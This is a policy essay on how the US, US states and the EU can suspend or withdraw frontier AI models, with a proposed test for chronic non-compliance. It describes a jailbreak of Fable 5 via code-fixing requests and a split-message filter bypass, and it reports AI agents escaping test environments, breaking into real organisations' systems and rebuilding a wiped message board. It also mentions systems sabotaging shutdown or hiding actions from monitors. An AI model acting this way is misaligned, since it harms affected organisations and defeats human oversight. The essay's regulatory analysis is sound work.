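Companies in the United States and the European Union do not need a permit to release an AI model, so regulators cannot restrict one the way California's regulator restricted Waymo's when it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. The US government has still stopped a model, because of how dangerous it looked at the time. Repeated violations play almost no part in existing powers or those Congress is considering, and where they do count, they mostly affect the size of a fine.

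### The suspension of Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it told federal agencies to strengthen their own cyber defences. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that it also called for a framework under which developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available, could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

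A week later, on 9 June, the US developer Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 worldwide, with safeguards that blocked certain requests about cybersecurity and biology. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end access by any foreign national to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a more powerful model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. US export rules can treat a foreign employee's use of a controlled model as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that this can extend to company software that sends requests to the model automatically. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

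The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The fullest explanation came from an unnamed official quoted by Axios. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the official said that the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems. The official thought this could happen within weeks. Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information about how to conduct a cyberattack, and the company's report prompted the order, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

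Anthropic complied but disputed the evidence. It understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, though the company expected somebody to find one eventually.

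The order therefore rested on one reported weakness in a model that had been on sale for three days. The government did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule, missing a deadline or failing to correct an earlier fault. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to provide a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but that dispute was over contract terms and was unrelated to how safely Anthropic ran its models.

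On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards that block more cybersecurity requests and pass them to a weaker model. Customers regained Fable 5 the next day, but some complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. The suspension therefore left customers with a more restricted model. The condition for lifting it had also changed, because the official had first said that the government's systems needed to be hardened, which Anthropic could not do. An operator cannot plan how to get a suspension lifted unless it knows which condition applies.

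### The security case and the charge of unwritten licensing

The best argument for the government is that it could not wait for a pattern of violations. A mine that breaks the same rule ten times usually gives inspectors ten chances to step in before anybody dies. If a model gives thousands of strangers the skills of an expert hacker, the first serious failure may do most of the damage. In the terms used earlier for plant closures, a very large *M* justifies acting on a small *p*. Anthropic had accepted a version of this reasoning in April, when it released an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to selected government and technology partners so that they could find and patch their vulnerabilities first. Asking for a few more weeks was a modest extension of the same idea.

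But *M* should include only the harm that the suspension prevents. If an attacker could get the same help from GPT-5.5, suspending Fable 5 prevented little harm and disrupted a service that, by Anthropic's count, reached hundreds of millions of people. The government could fairly answer that a test on easy bugs does not show what the same technique would find in a harder target. A technical assessment could have settled this, but none is public.

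Anthropic's objection to the standard is stronger than its objection to the evidence. It believes that every safeguard now in use is open to narrow jailbreaks, so if one jailbreak is enough to stop a model, the government can stop any model. US hazardous-waste law, as written, has the same defect, but EPA has at least published a policy on which violators it pursues hardest. Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

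Commerce's export controls also come with few procedural protections. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for such controls, exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rule on notice and a second chance. If the order rested on the 2018 law, that rule did not apply.

OpenAI's next release followed a similar course without any order. On 26 June the company launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had done this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic had become an implicit threat to every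 other developer. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI's limited launch came exactly two weeks after the order, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI would have refused the government's request without the threat.

In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework called for by the June order, but did not publish it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and who may read it. Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, warns that a president could use unpublished rules to hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or to decide which political party gets early access. In the same article, Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

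The government has a reason to keep part of such a framework secret, because a list of the exact capabilities that alarm it would be useful to an attacker. This does not justify hiding who decides, how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal. In mining, where the thresholds are public, the main drawback of publishing them is that some operators manage their numbers to stay below them. With AI models, nobody outside the process can tell whether a release went ahead because the model was safe or because the government favoured its developer.

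In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on AI regulation with Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies mainly on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Because it is voluntary, violating it repeatedly would not be illegal.

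### The FRONTIER Act

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give the government explicit power to stop a model. The more detailed one is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte with Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and all developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Each year an outside auditor would report whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework, and describe any material deviations. The bill does not define "substantially complied", so auditors would have to judge how serious a deviation must be to count as noncompliance. Nursing-home regulators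 solved a similar problem by grading each deficiency for the harm it could cause. The bill also attaches no extra consequence to a second or third bad audit.

Breaking these duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, so one violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. For the smallest company in the bill's top tier, with revenue just over $5 billion across three years, that is more than a fifth of average annual revenue. The burden would be much smaller for a company ten times the size. The maximum does not rise for repeat offenders.

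The bill does create a licence that the government can revoke, but independent verifiers would hold it, not developers. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier, licensed by a new Commerce Department official, to assess at least every six months whether their safeguards are adequate. The official would have to revoke a verifier's licence on finding, for example, that it had lost its independence from the AI industry, that it had departed from its approved plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or that models it verified were inadequately protected. A verifier could avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it had identified the flaw and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer had not carried out.

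The last ground on the list is the harshest, because it requires revocation if the verifier "has failed to comply with its obligations", with no mention of seriousness or repetition. If the clause is read literally, a verifier would lose its licence for filing one supplemental report a day late. The hazardous-waste rule, by contrast, allows termination for any breach but does not require it. Regulations could soften the effect, because the bill also calls for rules on when a verifier must take corrective action and when it must lose its licence. That would be wise if only a few organisations qualify as verifiers, since each revocation would leave a developer looking for a replacement.

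A developer that ignored its verifier would face lighter consequences. The bill requires the developer to describe, within 14 days, what it has done or intends to do about each recommended correction, and penalises it for misrepresenting this to the government, but does not clearly require it to make the corrections. If a developer promised in its framework to test whether each model could help with biological weapons, then skipped the test for three releases in a row, it would face fines and a published audit. Commerce could not stop the fourth release because of the earlier violations.

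Commerce could stop a model only if it found that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain types, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The order could cover all or part of the model's development, release or internal use. It would also cover modified versions and new models trained largely on the banned model's outputs, which would prevent a developer from relaunching the same model under another name.

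The second bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Its emergency power belongs to a different department and works quite differently.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Ground | An imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident that has already happened |
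| Duration | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time, each on a new finding | No limit stated |
| Conditions for lifting it | Stated in the order | None required |
| Challenge | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | Reconsideration within five days; silence counts as refusal |
| Fine for defying the order | Up to $10 million a day | Up to $20 million a day |
| Past violations | Not a ground | One factor in the size of a fine |

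The FRONTIER Act's procedure would have corrected much of what went wrong in June. Commerce would have had to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, and to show adequate evidence at a hearing if Anthropic asked for one. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could still cite another reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners, and argue that the limit did not apply.

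Anthropic's best argument, that GPT-5.5 could find the same bugs, might also have been less useful under the bill. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. GPT-5.5 is a foundation model, so its ability to find the bugs would not meet this exclusion. The wording makes some sense, because otherwise each developer could point to the others and none would be responsible. But it would also let the government suspend one model while equally capable rivals stayed on sale.

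### The AI Kill Switch Act and other federal proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the government order a proportionate response after a "covered incident". These incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

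The bill also provides that a minor violation corrected within 30 days of discovery "is not considered a violation". This is lenient toward ordinary operators, but it would also remove the evidence needed to identify chronic violators. A company could make the same small mistake every two months, correct it within a week each time, and still have a clean record when officials reviewed its previous violations. Minnesota's main pollution rule has a similar gap. Counting corrected violations without fining them would have preserved the record while still being lenient.

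The bill's definition of a covered incident might exclude a breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. An autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties, so a company could repeatedly lose control of its test systems without giving the government any power to act.

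Other proposals come closer to a permit. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require the National Security Agency to review covered models before release. MeriTalk reports that the review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

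Both bills focus on the period before release. Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a scheme that would also cover the company. AI companies would need federal charters, renewable every ten years, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Renewal is a natural time to examine a company's whole record, but ten years is a long time in this industry. Unless the scheme also allowed early revocation, a company that became a chronic violator in its first year could keep its charter for nine more.

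None of these proposals is law, and any not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, though Lieu, newly elected to the Democratic leadership, wants to pass it before the session ends. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill and may advance it without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

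Trahan's changes, outlined on 19 November without full bill text, would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. Officials could then act when a developer ignores its verifier. A regulator could also count the orders a developer disobeyed as a record of failed corrections. This version has a better chance of becoming law than the original because Democrats will control both chambers from January, although Trump has resisted rules that might slow the industry.

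### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. It also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act requires similar disclosures and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

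Neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's RAISE Act lets the state withdraw a model. California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped the prohibition. The amended act sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

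New York's law is therefore one of the few on AI models that treat repeat offenders differently. The effect will probably be small, because the maximum fine only triples, to $3 million, which is very little for a company that can spend billions on developing models. In the US air-pollution data, average fines rose about thirteenfold for high-priority violators.

Illinois may contribute more to a future test, because it is the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its safeguards, starting in 2028. Several years of audits would show whether a developer keeps departing from the same commitment, which a single incident report cannot do. The original FRONTIER Act might override the audit requirement, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause that displaces state rules.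 The bill would require its own annual audits instead. Trahan's revised outline would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission a standing power over general-purpose models that no US statute matches. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may also ask the provider to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning one with large effects across the EU.

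The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, the Commission could impose these fines from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the rules for AI systems used in high-risk settings such as hiring, but it did not propose changing the date for general-purpose models.

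Under Article 93, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model without repeated infringements, as long as the measure is "necessary and appropriate". This standard is nearly as broad as the US clauses on breach of any permit condition. A provider's history can still matter, because a withdrawal is easier to justify as necessary after a milder request has failed. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider that later broke them would then have a record of failing to carry out a correction it had designed itself.

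The Act's rules on fines give repetition no explicit weight. For general-purpose models, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate. The EU's data protection law, by contrast, lists "any relevant previous infringements" among the factors. The Commission could still treat a third identical breach as graver than the first, but a provider could object that the Act does not explicitly provide for this. The Act also does not make clear whether twelve separate one-month infringements, each corrected on request, count as one long infringement or twelve short ones.

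## Designing a chronic non-compliance test for AI authorisations

No AI law yet counts repeated violations towards a decision to stop a model, so a regulator that wanted to do this would have to design its own test. Several published proposals describe an AI authorisation, meaning a permit to deploy a frontier model under conditions, or something close to it. They give more guidance on developers' duties than on how to tell a chronic violator from an ordinary one, so the regulator would have to draw much of the test from the regulation of mines, waste plants, refineries and robotaxis.

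### Published proposals

Anthropic (2026) published the closest model in June. Its framework would not create a licence, but one option in it would let a government agency act against a large developer for any of four violations:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
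- the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Only the fines depend on repetition. They would increase with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue. The framework does not set a number of violations or a look-back period. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it would be one of the first companies the rules covered.

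Other proposals would let a single event end the permission. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) treats permission as a continuing state. The issuer could suspend or revoke a certificate after a material incident, on finding that the developer's evidence was inaccurate, when the system changed beyond its approved scope, or when regulators updated their thresholds. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would require AI chips to hold a current cryptographic licence for actions such as very large training runs. The licence would expire after a set time, so an authority could revoke permission after a violation by not renewing it. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes three tiers of licence, including one for training any model above 10²⁵ computing operations.

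In November 2026, a UK parliamentary committee called for a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services whose risks nobody can control, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make a government evaluation compulsory before the release of the most capable models, but the evaluators could only recommend changes. If they missed their deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A bad compliance record could still lead to penalties, but it could not stop a release.

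*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that even a good governance system only reduces risk, so regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for an isolated failure. A test based on repetition would help because repeated failures are better evidence that the system itself is poor.

### Which failures count as violations

Late incident reports and missed evaluations are the easiest violations to define. Anthropic's framework would give a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, while the FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours. A missed evaluation should normally count as more serious than a late report because, like a missing waste manifest, it deprives the regulator of information it needs. A report two days late is minor unless the developer was hiding something or the danger continued in the meantime.

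Failed safeguards are harder to define. If Anthropic is right that every current safeguard is open to some narrow jailbreak, counting each jailbreak would make every developer a chronic violator within weeks. The regulator could instead ask each applicant for authorisation to predict how often its safeguard will fail in a given kind of test. A violation would then be a failure rate clearly above the predicted one. No AI proposal described above contains this rule, which adapts the idea of making a robotaxi company predict its violation rate after an update.

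The ability to stop a system should also be a permit condition. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found that no stop occurred in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 left after screening. Where someone could have stopped a physical or agentic system but did not, the missing element was mostly technical. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a power to stop which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". A regulator could require shutdown drills with an outside observer and count a skipped or failed drill as a serious violation.

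The last candidate is a breach of the developer's own safety framework, the published document explaining how it will manage severe risks. Counting these breaches could reward vague promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only 25 percent for its policy on halting development, because the developer promised to pause "when necessary" without specifying what would trigger a pause. Such a promise is hard to break, whereas a developer that named an exact threshold could be in breach the first time a model crossed it.

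Minimum requirements would reduce this problem, and the FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official write them. The bill would also require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days. The regulator should add a rule that it judges conduct against the framework in force at the time. Otherwise, a developer could remove a breach from its record by rewriting the commitment it broke.

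### Does the record follow the model, the version or the developer?

A violation record attached to each model version would start clean with every release. It would also be hard to keep, because outsiders often cannot tell which version they are using. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general product name currently pointed to. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, has been available since May 2024, but the model behind it has changed several times. Abraham and Bucknall found no company that let an outsider match a model's response to the safety evaluation of the version that produced it.

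Besides changing the model itself, a company can change the filters around it, its standing instructions, the tools it can use or the rules that decide which model answers a request. Any of these could bring back a fault that the company had fixed, even if the version number stays the same.

The record should therefore follow the developer. Carnegie Endowment (2025) supports regulating all of a developer's activities, including some not tied to any one model, such as monitoring for sabotage by insiders. The record should also cover affiliates, which the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act defines by common control. Otherwise a company could move its next model to a subsidiary with no violations. As in mining, there should be an exception for a genuine change of owner.

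Each entry should name the version, the safeguard and the date of any correction. Otherwise the regulator could not tell whether a failure in June was the one the developer said it had fixed in February. Companies would also have to log changes that could affect safety. Abraham and Bucknall propose that new capabilities, measurable shifts in behaviour and changes to particular components should each trigger disclosure or a new evaluation. The regulator could make failing to report such a change a violation in itself.

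A restriction should usually apply to the model or function that causes the danger. A developer with a bad record may run an old translation model that has never caused trouble, and there is no safety reason to switch it off.

### Measuring exposure and finding violations

A count of violations needs a denominator, such as the number of test runs examined. After OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own agents in July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. That is about one in 35,000 transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs that July, or about 8 percent, according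 to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*.

The second rate is almost 3,000 times the first, but the two measure different things. The institute was running cyber evaluations, while Anthropic's total covered a much larger collection and counted only break-ins at real organisations. The gap therefore does not mean that the models had become more dangerous or that Anthropic had missed thousands of cases. The institute's sample is also small, so if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent. The ten runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions, but runs are the better count because several actions in one run may stem from a single decision by the agent.

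For a deployed model, the obvious denominator for the failure rate is the number of requests. Suppose one request in a million seeks help with a weapon, and a filter misses 1 percent of those. Each day, a company that handles a billion requests would let through ten, while a company that handles ten million would let through one every ten days. Although their filters are equally good, a fixed limit on failures would punish the larger company for its size, as it would a growing robotaxi fleet. But the larger company creates a hundred times as many opportunities for harm. The regulator should use the rate to judge competence and the total to decide how urgently to act.

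Assessors should calculate the failure rate over a fixed number of tests, because a developer can run thousands at little cost. A developer that chose its own questions could add easy ones until its failure rate looked acceptable, much as a factory can take extra samples on clean days. Assessors should draw up their own questions, keep them secret and use a comparable set each time.

No single source will find every violation. Even developers, who see the most, can misread the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The company also wiped a message board that the agents had set up, and the agents built a new one within days of evaluations restarting. A record limited to products on sale would omit both episodes, so the test should cover internal use.

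Embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could catch some of what its own staff miss. Anthropic committed to using them in September, and OpenAI followed. According to Anthropic's October announcement, the company has admitted staff from the nonprofit METR and can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. If assessors' findings counted towards losing an authorisation, the regulator should receive them at once and without redactions, even if the public version came later.

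Government testers do not depend on a developer for their income, but they may depend on it for access. The UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release. Terms of service can also hinder independent researchers. Of the nine companies Abraham and Bucknall examined, six had terms that restricted benchmarking or barred some competitive uses in ways that could discourage it. An authorisation could require companies to permit good-faith testing.

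How a finding was obtained also affects its weight. The institute ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters switched off, so the model's two unsanctioned actions are evidence about its behaviour but not about the protection customers receive.

### The look-back period

If the record follows the developer, the look-back period should be long enough to show whether the company's corrections last, even though it may replace a model within months. Anthropic's framework would require a risk report every six months. If an outside assessment came with each report, and a recurring fault had a 30 percent chance of showing up in each assessment, the chance of seeing it at least twice would be 9 percent in one year, 35 percent in two and 58 percent in three.

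Three years is a reasonable period for counting failed safeguards, and it is also the period over which the FRONTIER Act measures a developer's revenue and spending. One year is enough for minor paperwork violations, which matches the limit Texas sets for notices of violation. More frequent assessments would allow a shorter period, because the regulator would learn more each year. These figures are inferences from how often assessors would look, and a regulator should revise them once it knows how often faults recur.

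### One developer and three tests

An imaginary developer, Tarnwick, is in its first year under an authorisation, and assessors examine it eight times that year. In January they find that users can get past its filter against requests for help with dangerous pathogens by splitting a request over several messages, which works in 40 of 200 attempts. The regulator orders a correction, and in February Tarnwick certifies that it has fixed the fault in all its models and that no more than 1 percent of such attempts will now succeed.

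In April, assessors find that Tarnwick filed an incident report four days late, and the regulator sends a notice. In June, Tarnwick releases a new model. Assessors repeat the January test, and 18 of 200 split requests get through. The regulator issues a second order. Assessors find no problems in the other five assessments.

The regulator could apply three tests to this record:

1. **Formal actions.** This test borrows Delaware's old trigger of three formal actions, but within three years instead of five. Tarnwick has two orders, and the notice does not count, so it does not reach the trigger.
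2. **Average score.** On California's matrix, the January failure scores 25 and the late report could score 6. The June failure scores 31.25, because California adds a quarter for a first repeat. The total of 62.25 over eight assessments gives an average of 7.8, well below the 20 at which a facility leaves the "acceptable" band.
3. **Failure after a certified fix.** Tarnwick certified a rate of 1 percent, and assessors measured 9 percent. If the certified rate had been true, they should have seen about two successes in 200 attempts. The chance of 18 is negligible, so Tarnwick meets this test.

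The first test depends on how often the regulator chose to take formal action, and the second on how Tarnwick performs at a typical assessment. Only the third measures whether a correction lasted. Small choices by the regulator could reverse each result even if Tarnwick did nothing differently.

| Test | Tarnwick's result | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Three formal actions | Two, so no review | An order instead of a notice for the late report |
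| Average score | 7.8, acceptable | Three assessments instead of eight, which would raise the average to 20.75 |
| Failure after a certified fix | Met, so review | Treating the new model as a new record |

Existing scorecards of AI companies show the same weakness in averages. OpenAI came first in Abraham and Bucknall's ranking, with 23 points out of 37, and the nine companies averaged 44 percent. Those totals hide the most important finding, that none of the nine had a way for outsiders to connect an evaluation with the model on sale. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the policy on halting development makes up 20 percent of its group's score. A developer that scored 25 percent on that policy and full marks on the rest would get 85 percent for the group without saying when it would halt development.

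The failed-fix test should be the main trigger, but it has two weaknesses. First, a developer could fail it by chance. If only four of the 200 attempts had succeeded in June, the measured failure rate would have been 2 percent, twice what Tarnwick certified. But a filter with a true failure rate of 1 percent would let through four or more attempts about 14 percent of the time. In such a case, the regulator should run more tests before calling the fix a failure. Second, a developer could make the test easier to pass by certifying a high failure rate, so the regulator must be able to reject a rate that is too high.

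The second weakness is that a developer that breaks a different rule each time never fails the test. It might skip an evaluation, then file a false report, then miss a shutdown drill. A count of serious violations should cover this case, and it should count each violation so that the total does not depend on how many the regulator puts in one order.

Meeting either trigger should start a review with a fixed deadline, which Delaware's rule lacked. At Tarnwick, reviewers would first ask whether the company had tested the June model with split requests before releasing it. If it had not, it ignored a fault it knew about, which points to unwillingness or at least carelessness. If it had, and its testers missed a 9 percent failure rate, it may lack the skill to check its own work. Fines might help with unwillingness or carelessness, while outside testing before each release would suit a lack of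 skill.

### What the regulator could do

Limiting access to known customers, as the US government did with Mythos 5 in June 2026, works when the danger is misuse. It would do little about a model that breaks out of its test environment by itself, since a trusted customer's agent might do the same.

Switching off a capability is the nearest equivalent to keeping Waymo off freeways. The regulator could require Tarnwick to refuse all detailed requests about pathogens until it had repaired the filter. The regulator could also remove an agent's access to the internet or payment systems. Restricting a capability is less clear-cut than restricting freeway driving, because legitimate biology questions resemble dangerous ones. Customers complained about this when Fable 5 returned with tighter filters.

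A hold on the next release is the most promising response to a chronic violator that poses no immediate danger. Anthropic's framework includes it, and *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025), an academic proposal on a different duty, lists temporary suspension of future releases among its penalties. Customers keep their current service, while the developer falls further behind its rivals each month. The limit on Boeing's production similarly made growth depend on better quality control.

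However, the hold has to cover updates, because a company that can change a model without announcing it could deliver much of its next release through the current product. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" partly covers what to block. It includes changes that significantly alter how a model is deployed and require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune the model. The hold should still allow updates that repair the fault, so that customers aren't kept on the faulty version.

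Full withdrawal protects the public less if malicious users can find the same help elsewhere. If 80 percent of them moved to a rival whose filter failed half as often, withdrawal would prevent 60 percent of the harm. If the rival's filter was just as bad, it would prevent 20 percent. Everyone else would lose a service they may have built products on. Few companies meet the FRONTIER Act's top-tier threshold of $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so withdrawing one developer's models would push its customers towards a handful of others.

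The small number of AI developers also makes it hard for the regulator to base thresholds on industry comparisons. MSHA can compare a mine with the national rate for mines of its type, but a median of only five or six comparable AI companies would mean little, because one company's bad year would shift it. Absolute standards, such as the failure rate a developer has certified, avoid this problem.

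Existing AI rules give little guidance on when a stopped system may restart. Perez reviewed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specified when it could restart. For Tarnwick, the condition for restarting could be two rounds of 200 split requests, set by assessors on different dates, with a failure rate consistent with 1 percent.

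### Models that nobody can recall

All these responses assume that the developer still controls the model. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run them. After that, nobody can withdraw the existing copies, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, and the developer cannot make users install a correction. Revoking the developer's authorisation would stop its next model but not the copies already running on other people's computers.

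Regulators have a reason to require stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model as a service, because people can keep using downloaded copies after a regulator acts. Suppose a flaw causes the same amount of harm each month, and the regulator discovers it after one month. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the regulator can stop it then. If people used downloaded copies for two years in total, the flaw would cause 24 times as much harm.

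A developer's record could therefore matter most before it releases a model's weights. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers can choose intermediate options, such as giving access to approved researchers, and can widen access in stages while they monitor how people use the model. If a company had failed a certified fix, a regulator could limit it to hosted release until it had gone a set period without violations. The FRONTIER Act already lists the release of weights as a change that can call for a new risk assessment, but it doesn't connect this to the developer's past violations.

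Hidden markings in a model's weights and methods for inferring which model a modified copy came from can help investigators trace misuse. Both can be defeated with some effort, and neither stops a copy from running.

### Why an emergency power is still necessary

Under a test for chronic non-compliance, the regulator lets failures accumulate before acting, which is tolerable only if the early ones are survivable. If the trigger is three failures and each has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 27 percent chance of a catastrophe by the time the trigger is reached. If each has a 1 percent chance, the figure is about 3 percent. The regulator can safely wait for several late reports, but it has no reason to wait for a second case of a model helping a stranger build a weapon.

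The regulator needs a separate emergency power that doesn't depend on the developer's record, so that it can act on a first failure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to Rep. Trahan's office. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger was too close to wait. Short time limits and a hearing protect a developer that has done nothing wrong.

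An emergency power can't replace the pattern test either. Tarnwick's filter let through 9 percent of split requests, and officials could argue for months over whether that made a catastrophe imminent. A developer could repeat failures of this size for years without meeting an emergency standard. An emergency order should not count as a violation by itself, because the government may issue one against a company that has broken no rule, as it did in June 2026. Any breach behind the order should go on the record separately.

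### Objections to the test

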